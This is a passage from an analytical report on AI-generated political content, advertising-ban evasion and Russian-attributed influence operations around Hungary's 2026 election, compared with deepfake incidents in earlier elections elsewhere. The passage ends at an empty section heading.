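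In its March 2026 brief, Liberties identified another possible cause in the wording of Meta's rules. The English version bans any advertisement by or about a candidate, so Meta could enforce it by blocking the pages of known candidates. The Hungarian version can be read as banning a candidate's advertisement only if it seeks to influence the election, which would require Meta to judge each advertisement by its content. Liberties said the difference might be a careless translation, but found that Meta's decisions in Hungary fitted the narrower Hungarian reading better.

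### What NEM spent

Governing-party politicians founded NEM in late 2024 with figures from pro-government media and several influencers, according to Telex's *Hungarian pro-government movement conducts Europe's most expensive political ad campaign on YouTube* (2025). One founder later stood on the Fidesz party list. VSquare, an investigative news site, found that the company behind NEM started with only €7,500 in capital and did not disclose where its advertising money came from. Telex asked NEM about its funding but had received no answer by the time of publication.

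By July 2025, NEM had become the EU's largest buyer of political advertising on Google's platforms over a 30-day period. *AI content proliferates in Hungary ahead of next year's elections*, a report by the news agency AFP carried in the Daily Tribune, gives the most complete figure for the months before the bans. The table shows figures in each source's currency, with the sources' own euro conversions.

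| Period | Platform | NEM's spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several weeks to mid-July 2025 | Facebook | about HUF 40 million | Telex |
| Several weeks to mid-July 2025 | YouTube | about HUF 40 million | Telex |
| 15 June 2025 until the bans | Facebook and YouTube | more than €1.5 million | Daily Tribune |
| First month after Meta's ban | Meta | at least HUF 24 million (€62,000) | EDMO |
| 10 October to 4 December 2025 | Meta | at least HUF 24.7 million (€64,300) | Hunyadi and colleagues |
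| 10 October 2025 to 15 February 2026 | Meta | at least HUF 56 million (€148,360) | Krekó and Molnár |
| 6 October 2025 to 26 March 2026 | Meta | at least HUF 73 million (about €200,000) | Liberties, from Political Capital |

The periods overlap, so the rows cannot be added together. The amounts after the ban are minimums because Meta discloses spending only for advertisements it has classed as political, and only as a range. The top range starts at one million forints and has no upper limit. Of the 47 advertisements in the count to 4 December, 21 were in that range.

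Even so, NEM clearly spent much less after the ban. It had been paying more than €90,000 a week on Facebook and YouTube together. Afterwards, its known minimum spending on Meta's platforms was about €8,000 a week, and even five times that would be less than half the earlier rate. This was still a lot by the opposition's standards. In the first nine months of 2025, Tisza spent only about twice as much on Meta's platforms as NEM is known to have spent there in the eight weeks to 4 December.

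### The campaign in Pest County District 5

Bence Tuzson, the justice minister, was defending a constituency he had won in 2022 with 46 per cent of the vote. It covers five municipalities, Dunakeszi, Göd, Fót, Csömör and Csomád. According to Lakmusz, the anonymous page "Not our war" had placed 132 advertisements for its AI war films by 20 February, 93 targeting those municipalities and 39 the whole country. Meta had removed 18 of them, all for being too violent rather than for being political.

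The campaign continued to grow. Demény and colleagues, writing in April, counted 380 advertisements from "Not our war" and 93 from a similar page, "Not our path". They say all of these targeted only District 5, which conflicts with Lakmusz's count of the earlier ones. According to Liberties, "Not our war" began concentrating on the constituency in mid-January and advertised nowhere else from February. Meta eventually classed some of the advertisements as political, but by then four videos had each been played between 182,000 and 210,000 times.

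About 76,000 people can vote in the constituency. Dividing the plays by the number of voters gives:

- 182,000 ÷ 76,000 ≈ 2.4 plays per voter for the least played of the four videos
- 210,000 ÷ 76,000 ≈ 2.8 plays per voter for the most played

Plays include repeats, so 200,000 plays could come from 50,000 people who were each shown the video four times. Some viewers lived outside the district, since part of the early advertising was nationwide. Others lived in the district but were too young to vote, and some voters do not use Facebook. The play counts therefore do not mean that every voter saw each video two or three times.

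Reach is a better guide, but it also has limits. By 20 February, ads for the most widely advertised film had reached 77,000 users, slightly more than the district's electorate. As not every voter is on Facebook, some of those users must have been ineligible to vote there. If only half were local voters, the film would still have reached about half the electorate. That would be remarkable for such an obscure page, but Meta's figures do not show how many of the users were local voters.

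Other pages promoted Tuzson more directly. Three new pages, presented as sources of lifestyle tips, entertainment or regional news, ran 1,257 advertisements between 9 October and 26 January, mostly for short videos featuring the minister. Meta classed 45 of the advertisements, or 4 per cent, as political. EDMO's *The Matryoshkas operation has been activated* later reported that nine pages supported Tuzson. Pages such as Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures") used AI videos to promote candidates of small opposition parties against Tisza's candidates, although those parties denied any connection with the pages.

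Nobody has publicly identified who ran Not our war. The label the TTPA requires on political advertisements would have named the sponsor.

### Where the campaign moved

Liberties' Phase III brief covers the official campaign, from 21 February to 11 April 2026. It examines whether the platforms enforced their bans, whether the public could still trace political advertising, and how campaigners adapted. It draws on work by Political Capital, Lakmusz and the news sites Telex, 444 and HVG, and on material the platforms published. Its figures on NEM come from Political Capital, so they don't independently confirm Political Capital's findings.

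According to these figures, NEM launched 183 political advertisements on Meta's platforms between the ban and 26 March, and Meta later classed 84 per cent of them as political. Liberties mainly criticised Meta for treating each breach as a separate incident and imposing no lasting penalty on an advertiser that kept breaking the rules.

Checks on who was advertising were also weak. On 30 March somebody created a Facebook profile under the name Károly Spingler, with a photograph of a Russian businessman. Within days the profile had run at least 34 advertisements attacking Tisza or promoting pro-government stories, at a cost of more than HUF 1.89 million (about €5,000). Liberties reports that at least 6.8 million users saw the advertisements before Meta removed many of them. Hungary has fewer than ten million people, so that figure probably adds up the audiences of separate advertisements and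 counts many users several times.

Part of the campaign moved away from paid advertising. Fidesz had been preparing for this since May 2025, when it founded the Warriors' Club, also translated as the Fight Club. Its members react to, comment on and share pro-government posts so that Facebook shows them to more people. The Digital Civic Circles followed, with a milder tone and a wider membership. Krekó and Molnár counted more than 4,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to join or interact with these two groups, and Google filed similar ones under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles". The Circles' advertisements often led to forms that collected personal data, which let the organisers contact supporters without buying more advertising.

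Some of the unpaid support came from fake or pseudonymous accounts. In March 2026 Telex exposed a network of them, linked to the wider pro-government camp, that manipulated Facebook's recommendations and later also ran advertisements. The alleged sponsor of some of those advertisements denied any involvement.

Influencers offered another way around the ban. In December pro-government influencers travelled with Orbán to an EU summit and posted repeatedly on the government's themes. Hungarian media also reported attempts to recruit small TikTok influencers for pay. When a campaigner pays an influencer directly for an ordinary post, the platform sells no advertisement, so nothing appears in its advertising library. TikTok's rules forbid such payments, but the company has little means of detecting them.

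Liberties was much less certain about TikTok and YouTube than about Facebook. It found no public evidence of evasion on YouTube comparable to NEM's on Facebook. But Google removes prohibited advertisements from its public records, so researchers who did not see them at the time cannot find them later. TikTok's library returned no results for Orbán, Magyar or Tisza when Liberties searched it earlier in the year. The lack of known cases might mean that the bans worked on these platforms, or only that outsiders could not see the breaches.

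### Fewer advertisements, but not from everyone

The ban did reduce political advertising on Facebook. Hunyadi and colleagues found that by December 2025 most of the big political advertisers had either stopped or switched to material that was much less political. EDMO also found a clear fall in volume compared with earlier elections. The exact size of the fall is unknown because spending on undetected advertisements remains hidden, but it must have hurt the government side most, since it had been buying nearly all the advertising. DW reported that Fidesz and its allies had spent almost €2.5 million on Facebook in the month before 21 September, five times as much as all the Czech parties together in the final stretch of their own campaign. Hunyadi and colleagues thought the new activist groups had only partly made up for the lost reach.

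Liberties concludes more pessimistically that the bans "did not reduce online attempts to influence voters". Its briefs show convincingly that campaigners found other methods, but do not measure whether those methods reached as many people as the old advertising. *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Arning's summary of the research on Liberties' website, makes a more cautious claim that the evidence supports better: the advertisements became harder to find but did not disappear.

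Fourteen of the 106 Fidesz constituency candidates went on advertising on their own Facebook pages, placing 181 advertisements in January 2026. Meta had classed only 19 of these as political when Lakmusz published *Despite Meta's ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026). Such counts depend heavily on the date they are made. Of 456 advertisements that Fidesz politicians and organisations launched between 1 January and 11 February, Meta had classed 31 per cent as political by 13 February and 71 per cent three days later.

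Over the same six weeks, pages linked to the Democratic Coalition ran one advertisement and Tisza's pages ran none. Tisza had never relied much on advertising, so it probably lost less by obeying the ban than Fidesz would have. But because enforcement was weak, the side with the most money could still buy some of the reach that the ban was meant to deny everyone.

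## Anonymous TikTok accounts and Russian influence operations

NEM put its name on its videos and paid Facebook to spread them. On TikTok, hundreds of AI videos with similar messages came from accounts whose owners nobody has identified. Reports during the campaign often mentioned these accounts together with fake news sites that researchers attribute to a Russian group and a plan to help Orbán that the Kremlin had reportedly approved. Each involves a different kind of evidence, and nobody has shown that the TikTok accounts were Russian.

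### The TikTok accounts

On 20 March 2026 the news-rating company NewsGuard published *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026), a report on 34 of these accounts. According to the report, the accounts had posted hundreds of AI videos that attacked Magyar or supported Orbán, with about 10 million views in total. The main sign of coordination was that 22 of the accounts had been created within two days in January. All the accounts were anonymous, and their profile pictures were AI-generated images or graphics with the Hungarian flag.

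Some videos showed talking animals or vegetables complaining about Magyar, while others imitated television news. An account called BrüsszelÜzem ("Brussels Operation") posted six reports with an AI-generated presenter. The reports presented real footage of Magyar looking irritated by technical problems at press events as evidence of dangerous aggression. In one, an invented behavioural scientist said by telephone that such behaviour can turn physical. NewsGuard ran the reports through Hive, an AI-detection program, which rated the presenter and the experts as AI-generated with 100 per cent certainty.

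Another account, Hunywood, used deepfakes of the actors Johnny Depp and Leonardo DiCaprio and the boxer Jake Paul. In one, Depp sits in a luxury restaurant and warns that electricity will cost more under Magyar. Hunywood labelled its videos as AI-generated, but BrüsszelÜzem did not. BrüsszelÜzem's news reports averaged about 64,000 views each, compared with about 8,000 for Hunywood's celebrity videos.

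After NewsGuard sent TikTok a sample, TikTok banned the accounts, saying they belonged to "a covert influence operation that we had previously disrupted". NewsGuard could not trace where the operators were.

In mid-March, Lakmusz's *The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated* described 17 new TikTok channels of this kind, one of which showed an AI-generated Magyar, injected with a "truth serum", speaking against his own party. By 10 April, Lakmusz had counted at least 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages, with at least 3,000 videos between them (*A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints*). The videos were similar in length, appeared at similar intervals and in some cases carried similarly worded AI notices. TikTok kept deleting accounts and new ones kept appearing, while the Facebook pages stayed up almost without interruption. Lakmusz's count may include the accounts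 NewsGuard found, so the two totals cannot be added together.

The best clue to the network's origin points to Hungary. About half of the pages in Lakmusz's first search followed a TikTok channel linked to a celebrity close to the government. They also followed a journalist from a pro-government newspaper who had trained with Megafon, a group of pro-government influencers. Anyone can follow a public account, so these follows do not identify the pages' owners.

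The case for Russian involvement rests on similarities to an earlier campaign in Moldova. Before an election there, NewsGuard found 50 anonymous TikTok accounts attacking the country's pro-European president, Maia Sandu. On 10 March Magyar predicted that Fidesz and Russian intelligence would run a smear campaign already tested in Moldova, mainly on TikTok. But the method is cheap and easy to copy, so the similarity doesn't prove Russian involvement.

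TikTok had acted against six covert networks since December, according to The Record's *TikTok removes covert networks ahead of Hungary vote as disinformation concerns grow*. Most favoured Orbán's party, Fidesz, but some of the smaller ones criticised it.

### Comments on Orbán's livestreams

Researchers from the Romanian investigative outlet Context and the company Qriton Technologies studied coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) in TikTok comments. For *CIB Analysis*, Biro, Timofte and colleagues collected 257,667 comments from 12,558 users on 19 live sessions that Orbán hosted between 18 and 29 March, an average of about 13,600 per session and 20 per user. Identical messages appeared hundreds or thousands of times within a single broadcast. The researchers believe the purpose was to crowd out real discussion rather than to persuade anyone.

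The total includes genuine comments, so it does not show how many were automated. The researchers see signs of automation, but they also describe messages "copied and pasted on instruction", which people such as the members of the Warriors' Club can do by hand. The repetition is therefore better evidence of coordination than of bots, and it does not show who organised the comments. Posting the same sentence many times also does not require generative AI.

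### How Storm-1516 plants a story

Researchers have much better grounds for attributing a series of invented scandals to Russia. They call the group behind them Storm-1516, Microsoft's code name for it. Clemson University in South Carolina first identified the group in 2023. In December 2025 Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over allegations that Russia had interfered in the German federal election (Paternoster, 2026, *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary's elections*).

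The attack on Gábor Iványi, a Methodist pastor and critic of Orbán, shows how the group works. According to Telex's *Russian-backed smear campaign launched against Orbán critic Methodist pastor* (2026), somebody registered a domain for a news site called Oknyomozó Riport ("Investigative Report") on 18 February. The operators filled the site with AI-generated text and stock photographs, and dated articles as far back as 2024 to make it look established. On 20 February they published an article accusing Iványi, without any source, of sexually abusing 15 former pupils. It also described Magyar as a close ally who considered the pastor his "spiritual leader".

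An X account that mostly posts Fidesz propaganda shared the article first, but only a few hundred people saw the post. The next day 17 English-language channels from Nigeria, with tens of thousands of followers, published the story within a few hours. They made it look as if the story was getting international attention, but they were not the way to reach Hungarian voters.

A Facebook page that had begun the previous summer as a car repair shop took the name of the fake site on 20 February and bought two advertisements. Within 24 hours, one had reached 35,000 people and the other 90,000, most of them over 55. Telex found that real Hungarian users were by then reacting to and sharing the posts. Iványi rejected the accusations and pressed charges, according to Lakmusz's *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures*.

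A month later, another new site published an article and video accusing Tisza's defence expert Ruszin-Szendi and his cousin of recruiting young Hungarians to fight in Ukraine. As evidence, the site presented a forged leaflet with Ruszin-Szendi's email address and a telephone number from the cousin's company. Lakmusz's *Weber's words manipulated, a very expensive toilet* reported that the phone numbers were real. Meta removed one of the five Facebook advertisements for the story as political, but another ran for a week.

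The third case, in late March, falsely linked Ágnes Forsthoffer, a vice-president of Tisza, to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The forgers took an authentic email from the published Epstein files that mentioned an Ágnes from New York and altered it to make her Hungarian. Lakmusz found the original email, which had nothing to do with Hungary, and reported this in *A Russian attempt to embroil an opposition politician in the Epstein case*.

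One fake site copied the design of Euronews and claimed that Magyar had insulted Donald Trump at a rally. Another copied Tisza's website to announce the return of conscription. A Facebook page registered as a beauty salon ran two advertisements with the conscription claim, though Paternoster found no trace of such a salon in Hungary. Fidesz was making the same accusation against Tisza, but there is no evidence that it was behind the advertisements.

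The attribution of these stories comes mainly from *Disinformation update* by the Gnida Project, a group that tracks Russian disinformation. The group looks at how a story is built and which accounts spread it. In Hungary it also noticed that most of the videos were in vertical format with unusual dimensions, which suggests a contractor working specifically on Hungary. Lakmusz and Telex relied on the group's attributions, so their reports do not confirm them independently. The Gnida Project calls some of its attributions only "likely".

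Clemson researchers Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) provide separate support in *Hungary for more?*, which describes the Hungarian campaign as aligned with Storm-1516 and identifies both influencers who were probably paid and marketing accounts with links to Africa. Their evidence includes 36 TikTok accounts with 10,000 to 80,000 followers each, according to Defense One's *Orbán’s loss won’t stop Russian influence campaigns, but it shows they’re beatable* (2026). These accounts promoted products until January 2026, when they began posting political content in line with Russian narratives.

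Repeated use of the same accounts is stronger evidence than a similar style, which a rival could imitate more easily, but it does not show who ordered a particular story. For the link to the Russian state, Telex cites a Washington Post investigation and US Treasury sanctions documents that tie Storm-1516 to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

AI had a limited role in the three main cases. It supplied filler for the Iványi site, but the Epstein story needed only a few altered words in an email. The clearest exception was a video from around 1 March that showed Magyar standing up in a church in soiled trousers, supposedly because of drug use. The Gnida Project considered it AI-generated and probably the work of Storm-1516. The fake Euronews report also had an AI-generated voiceover.

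### Matryoshka's borrowed logos

Storm-1516 usually invents a news site, while Matryoshka, another pro-Russian operation, makes short videos that look like reports from real, well-known media or organisations. One with Microsoft's logo claimed that Ukrainian hackers were attacking Hungarian airports and banks. Another, supposedly from the French newspaper Le Monde, accused a Ukrainian artist of poisoning Hungarian dogs, according to Euronews (2026). NewsGuard counted five new false claims from Matryoshka in three days in mid-March, including one that Volodymyr Zelensky had sent an "HIV squad" of women to infect Hungarian men.

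Some of the claims became more violent. Kyiv Post's *'Kill Orbán'* describes a post that falsely attributed a call for a "bloody revolution" in Hungary to an official in Zelensky's office. According to Antibot4Navalny, a group also known as Bot Blocker that monitors the Matryoshka network, the network normally takes at least 24 hours to exploit something already in the news, but now it seemed to be anticipating events.

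Antibot4Navalny told Lakmusz that the videos mostly appear on X, TikTok and Telegram, on profiles hijacked from real people. The profiles go offline for good after one or two posts. Most posts on X had around 100,000 views, but the group thought the views were most likely artificial. All the posts EDMO described were in English, and the stories did not catch on in Hungary. Somebody also emailed many of the stories to Lakmusz, perhaps hoping that a fact-check would publicise them.

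Defense One credits Matryoshka with a more prominent success, saying that the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, repeated one of its claims in Budapest when he accused Ukraine of interfering in the election. The evidence for this is weak. Orbán's government had been making similar accusations in public, and Vance was there to support Orbán, so he did not need an obscure video on X as a source.

### The reported Kremlin plan

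In March, three news organisations reported plans in Moscow to help Orbán win. Each described a different operation and had a different kind of evidence.

In *Putin’s GRU-linked Election Fixers Are Already in Budapest to Help Orbán*, published by VSquare on 6 March, Panyi (2026) was the first to report that a three-person team working for the GRU had arrived in Budapest some weeks earlier. Sergei Kiriyenko, Vladimir Putin's first deputy chief of staff, was reportedly overseeing the operation. The plan was to place social media specialists in the Russian embassy with diplomatic or service passports, which would protect them from expulsion. Panyi's sources were unnamed national security officials from three European countries. One source said that Kiriyenko's people were in contact with campaign staff connected to the Hungarian government. Panyi wrote that it was unclear whether the team had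 begun work.

Five days later the Financial Times reported that the Kremlin had approved a plan by the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm that had earlier cloned Western news sites in an operation known as Doppelganger. The newspaper's reporters had seen the proposal, but relied on people familiar with the matter for the claim that the Kremlin had approved it. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Backs Disinfo Campaign to Aid Orbán’s Re-Election Bid* (2026), the firm wanted to spread pro-Orbán memes, infographics and short videos that would look like the work of ordinary Hungarians, and to have influential Hungarians share them.

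On 21 March the Washington Post reported a more extreme proposal from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Officers worried about Orbán's poll numbers had suggested staging an assassination attempt on him, which they called "the Gamechanger", to shift voters' attention from the economy to security. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary Votes. Moscow Decides?*, a European intelligence service had obtained and authenticated the internal document containing the proposal.

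No staged attack took place. Shortly before the election, Serbia and Hungary announced that explosives had been found near a pipeline carrying Russian gas. According to The Kyiv Independent, the Hungarian opposition suggested that this might be a Russian false-flag operation, but that remained a suspicion.

The documents are good evidence that Russian agencies wanted Orbán to win and were working on ways to help him. They do not show that anyone carried out the proposals. The Gnida Project had every reason to look for an influence operation by the Social Design Agency in the Hungarian election, but its update on campaigns up to 28 March noted that nobody had yet reported one. The anonymous TikTok videos are as consistent with a domestic campaign as with the agency's proposal.

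Later accounts blurred these distinctions. Lakmusz's *A van full of cash and a little help from the Russians* said, citing the Financial Times, that the team in Budapest came from the Social Design Agency, although VSquare had linked the team to the GRU. Defense One wrote that the Kremlin sent Kiriyenko himself in April, but VSquare had reported that he directed a team already there in early March.

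Moscow denied the allegations. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told the Financial Times, "You are most likely making mistaken conclusions based on fake [news]." Orbán's government called the report a "leftwing fake accusation".

### The leaked calls

Journalists also uncovered direct cooperation between the Hungarian and Russian governments. In March, according to Defense One, news broke that Hungary's foreign minister, Szijjártó, had worked with his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, to influence votes in the EU. VSquare's investigations in April drew on transcripts of phone calls between the two men. Baltic News' *Study* dates the scandal over the leaked audio to 8 April, four days before the election.

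In *Goulash*, the journalist Panyi (2026) describes Lavrov as the "Kremlin handler" of Szijjártó, which is Panyi's own interpretation. Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, described the relationship to the New York Times as "open Russian cooperation" rather than covert interference. On that view, the calls revealed how far a publicly declared policy went.

There is no clear evidence that Szijjártó or an ally dismissed the calls as AI fakes, so the calls cannot serve as an example of the liar's dividend, in which someone confronted with a genuine recording claims it is fake. The many AI-generated voices in the campaign would have made that an obvious excuse. Moscow and Budapest did issue denials in March, but they were denying the reported plan, and by "fake" they meant false reporting rather than synthetic audio.

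If anyone tried that excuse, it does not seem to have worked. Political Capital thought that reports of the contacts with Lavrov and Putin hurt Fidesz, because they helped Tisza present Fidesz's Russia policy as dependence and a threat to Hungarian sovereignty.

### Foreign and domestic reach

The table compares some of the operations with one of NEM's most widely seen videos.

| Material | Attribution | Documented use of AI | Known audience |
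|---|---|---|---|
| NEM's Santa Claus video | NEM, which published it openly | Whole video | 17 million plays; ads reached at least 1.9 million accounts |
| 34 TikTok accounts | Unknown | Videos and many profile pictures | About 10 million views |
| Iványi story | Storm-1516 | Filler articles | Larger of two ads reached 90,000 people in a day |
| Ruszin-Szendi story | Storm-1516 | Not established | One ad reached nearly 100,000 people |
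| Conscription claim | Storm-1516 | Not established | Two ads reached more than 20,000 people |
| Matryoshka videos on X | Matryoshka | Not established | About 100,000 views for most posts, probably inflated |

The Santa Claus video's advertising reach was at least nineteen times that of the most successful Storm-1516 advertisement in the table, and it was only one of NEM's videos. Fidesz also had friendly media, whereas EDMO found that none of the Storm-1516 stories it examined reached the mainstream media. After the election, a Lakmusz journalist told Global Voices (*Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, 2026) that none of the fakes of Russian origin Lakmusz had examined had spread widely. Experts cited by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory estimated that at least 90 per cent of the disinformation was domestic. This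 is best read as a rough judgement, since so many of the accounts have no known owner.

An account's location is weak evidence of who is using it. Alliance4Europe found hundreds of fake X profiles, run mainly from Nigeria, other West African countries and parts of Asia, that promoted pro-Orbán and pro-Russian posts in Hungarian. It had first noticed the network during the Dutch election of October 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *NGO points out online foreign influence at elections*. In March, foreign profiles with Scandinavian or Asian-sounding names, almost certainly fake, boosted the Hungarian-made AI pictures of the Ukrainian cash van that appeared in Hungary's pro-government media.

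Russian and Hungarian propaganda are harder to tell apart by their ideas than by the accounts that spread them. Reuters' *Coordinated Telegram posts push pro-Orban narratives on eve of Hungary vote* (2026) reports the data firm Vox Harbor's analysis of more than 628,000 Telegram messages from over 30,000 groups. Hungarian channels most often forwarded material from a right-wing German-language site, and the next six sources all had connections to Russia. Operators translated the material and adapted it for Hungarians. Telegram has a smaller audience in Hungary than Facebook or TikTok, but Vox Harbor regards it as an "incubator" for stories that later appear elsewhere. Reuters found hundreds of posts on Facebook and Twitter with the same themes, often under identical headlines.

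Krekó told Reuters that Political Capital and its partners had found the same narratives on TikTok and Facebook, and that much of the material seemed to be translated Russian content. Matching headlines do not show who copied whom, and Orbán had been warning voters about Ukraine and the war since 2022. Even if a story started in Moscow, it may have reached most of its audience through Hungarians. The media analysis firm Repsense studied about 180,000 Facebook posts and comments and 15,000 TikTok videos, and concluded that narratives in line with the Kremlin's were amplified mainly by Orbán's own campaign, Baltic News reports.

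The foreign policy analyst Botond Feledy told Lakmusz that Moscow had a vital interest in keeping Orbán in power but did not need to run every campaign itself, because domestic actors were already doing much of this themselves. He thought people overestimated how much Russian fakes could affect a single election and underestimated how much years of conspiracy theories had divided Hungarian society.

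## How Hungary compares with the United States, Poland, Georgia and other elections

Demény and colleagues compare the Hungarian campaign with earlier ones in the United States, Germany, Ireland and Slovakia. The table also includes Poland and Georgia, and puts Hungary last.

| Election | Material | Maker or publisher | Time before the vote | Disclosure of AI | Known audience | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
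| Slovakia, September 2023 | Audio of a party leader planning to rig the vote | Unknown | 2 days | None known | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Denials; police inquiries |
| Poland, October 2023 | Prime minister's cloned voice reading leaked emails | Civic Platform, in opposition | About 7 weeks | Only after criticism | Not established | Public criticism |
| New Hampshire primary, January 2024 | Robocall in Joe Biden's voice | Political consultant | 2 days | None | 5,000–25,000 people | Fine; trial and acquittal |
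| United States, November 2024 | Fake Kamala Harris advertisement | YouTube channel; Elon Musk reposted it | Over 3 months | "Parody" in the original title only | Over 100 million views | State law, largely blocked by a court |
| United States, November 2024 | "Swifties for Trump" images | Supporters; Donald Trump reposted them | 11 weeks | "Satire" on at least one image | Not established | Taylor Swift objected publicly |
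| Georgia, October 2024 | Cloned voices of the president and an opposition leader | Anonymous accounts | Final 2 months | Not established | Not established | Report by an election watchdog |
| Germany, February 2025 | Nostalgic AI video | Alice Weidel, co-chair of the opposition AfD | Under 2 months | Not established | 730,000 views | None known |
| Germany, February 2025 | AI images and videos of Friedrich Merz | Russian-backed campaign | Final weeks | None known | Not established; 700 fake profiles spread them | Exposure by researchers |
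| Ireland, October 2025 | Video of a candidate withdrawing | Unknown | 3 days | Not established | Not established | Removal by Meta |
| Hungary, April 2026 | AI videos of opponents, war and tax rises | Fidesz, its politicians and NEM | About 8 months onwards | Inconsistent | About 90 million plays | Removal of some advertisements |

### Fakes released just before the vote

Two days before Slovakia's election on 30 September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. According to Wired's *Slovakia’s Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023), the supposed plan included buying votes from the Roma minority. Both quickly denied that the conversation had taken place, but the country's pre-election silence had begun, so the media could not discuss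 the matter as they normally would.

The recording spread through social networks and chain emails, and tens of thousands of people heard it, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). An analyst quoted in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) put the number in the hundreds of thousands. The International Press Institute reported that the clip started on Telegram and that its original source was almost impossible to identify with certainty. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court, shared a link with his more than 10,000 Telegram followers, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023).

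Other fakes had appeared earlier in the campaign. In one, Šimečka's cloned voice announced a plan to raise beer prices by 70 to 100 per cent. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, records that Meta reviewed some of the earlier videos and left them online because they carried a disclaimer.

The New Hampshire robocall came equally late, but investigators found the man behind it. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, a clone of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the call. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted commissioning it and said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him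 of criminal charges in June 2025. Biden won the primary easily, even though supporters had to write in his name.

In Ireland, AI videos targeted Catherine Connolly, an independent candidate for president. One on TikTok showed her professing her love for "money, the banks, and Hamas". Three days before the vote of 24 October 2025, another appeared to show her leaving the race. Someone had tried the same tactic against a candidate in Bangladesh in January 2024, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. A fake withdrawal can reduce a candidate's vote without changing anyone's opinion of them, if it convinces supporters that there is no longer any point in voting for them.

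*Beyond Imagining* (Pinkas, 2024), a survey for the security company Check Point, found that convincing fakes often appear shortly before election day, which leaves fact-checkers little time. The clearest consequence of a deepfake in any of these campaigns was for a candidate rather than voters. Muharrem İnce withdrew from Turkey's 2023 presidential race and gave a sexualised deepfake as the reason. Observers had already given him no chance of winning, according to bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education.

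### Parties and candidates that published AI content themselves

The manipulated Polish audio that people compare with Hungary's deepfakes is most likely an advertisement by Civic Platform, Donald Tusk's party. In August 2023, while in opposition, the party posted a video that alternated real footage of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki with an AI version of his voice reading from emails leaked from his chief of staff's account. Civic Platform acknowledged using AI only after critics complained.

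Balázs Orbán's pension clip used much the same technique, but Magyar had neither spoken nor written the sentences about pensions, whereas Civic Platform imitated Morawiecki's voice reading sentences he had apparently written. A Polish viewer could still falsely believe that the prime minister had been recorded saying them.

In the United States, prominent people spread AI content under their own names. In July 2024, a YouTube channel called Mr Reagan published a fake Kamala Harris advertisement in which a clone of her voice says she is a "deep state puppet". The title included the word "parody", but Elon Musk left that word out when he reposted the video on X, where it drew more than 100 million views. The Fidesz parliamentary group likewise removed a disclosure when it cut the announcement from its cardboard video. After Musk's repost, California passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes,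 but a federal judge soon blocked most of it on free-speech grounds.

The "Swifties for Trump" images showed Taylor Swift and her fans supporting Donald Trump. Trump reposted them in August 2024 and accepted the invented endorsement. Swift cited the images three weeks later when she endorsed Harris, so the fake may well have hurt Trump more than it helped him.

Germany's far-right AfD used AI videos to contrast immigrants with idealised blond, blue-eyed Germans. Weidel shared one with a caption about how beautiful Germany used to be. Demény and colleagues call it a deepfake, but their account of the party's videos suggests that it showed only invented people, in which case it was not strictly a deepfake. The material about Merz, the conservative candidate for chancellor, targeted a real person but had a foreign sponsor.

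All parties in India had already used AI tools to manipulate voters on an unprecedented scale, according to the German foreign policy journal Internationale Politik (2024). Any claim that Hungary set a record for AI use in campaigning can therefore hold only for Europe.

### Georgia's pictures of war

Georgia's election of 26 October 2024 is the closest political parallel to Hungary's. The ruling party, Georgian Dream, told voters that the West, Ukraine and the opposition wanted to drag the country into war. DFRLab's *Georgian Dream promotes images of bombed Ukrainian cities* (2024) describes how, a month before the vote, the party put up street banners contrasting bombed Ukrainian cities with peaceful Georgian ones and promoted a video version online. Fidesz later based its campaign on the same fear, but instead of pictures of real destruction in Ukraine, it used AI to show Hungarians dying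 in a war that Hungary had not joined.

The party also paid to reach more people on Facebook. DFRLab's *Georgia’s ruling party using Facebook ads to claim Western interference* (2024) examined political advertisements that ran on five Facebook pages between June and 20 October. The pages belonged to the party, the prime minister and two media outlets close to the government. Because Georgia is outside the EU, the EU's advertising rules did not apply there.

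Most of the fabricated news in the Georgian campaign does not seem to have needed AI. EDMO describes how someone cut a clip of an opposition politician from a 2020 broadcast and presented it as new. Government opponents also used edited videos, which changed the slogans on Georgian Dream's banners. In a separate article, EDMO called the ruling party and the government the country's primary source of disinformation, a role they had previously left to others.

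Before Georgia's 2024 election, the election watchdog ISFED found that anonymous actors had cloned the voices of President Salome Zourabichvili and the opposition leader Giorgi Gakharia, according to OC Media's *Deep fakes ‘target’ Georgian opposition on TikTok ahead of elections* (2024). One anonymous TikTok account published AI images of what Georgia would supposedly look like if the previous government returned. A pro-opposition account also used an AI image, which showed crowds celebrating Georgian Dream's defeat.

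Hours after ISFED published its findings, Georgia's State Security Service warned that political groups were preparing deepfakes of officials and would pass them off as leaks from the service. The prime minister blamed the "radical opposition and their foreign patrons". OC Media pointed out that the service had never addressed allegations from 2021 that it illegally spied on members of the clergy. The warning may have been sincere, but it also made it easier for the government to dismiss any genuine recording that later came out as a fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The Hungarian government is not known to have issued a similar warning.

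### Did a deepfake decide the Slovak election?

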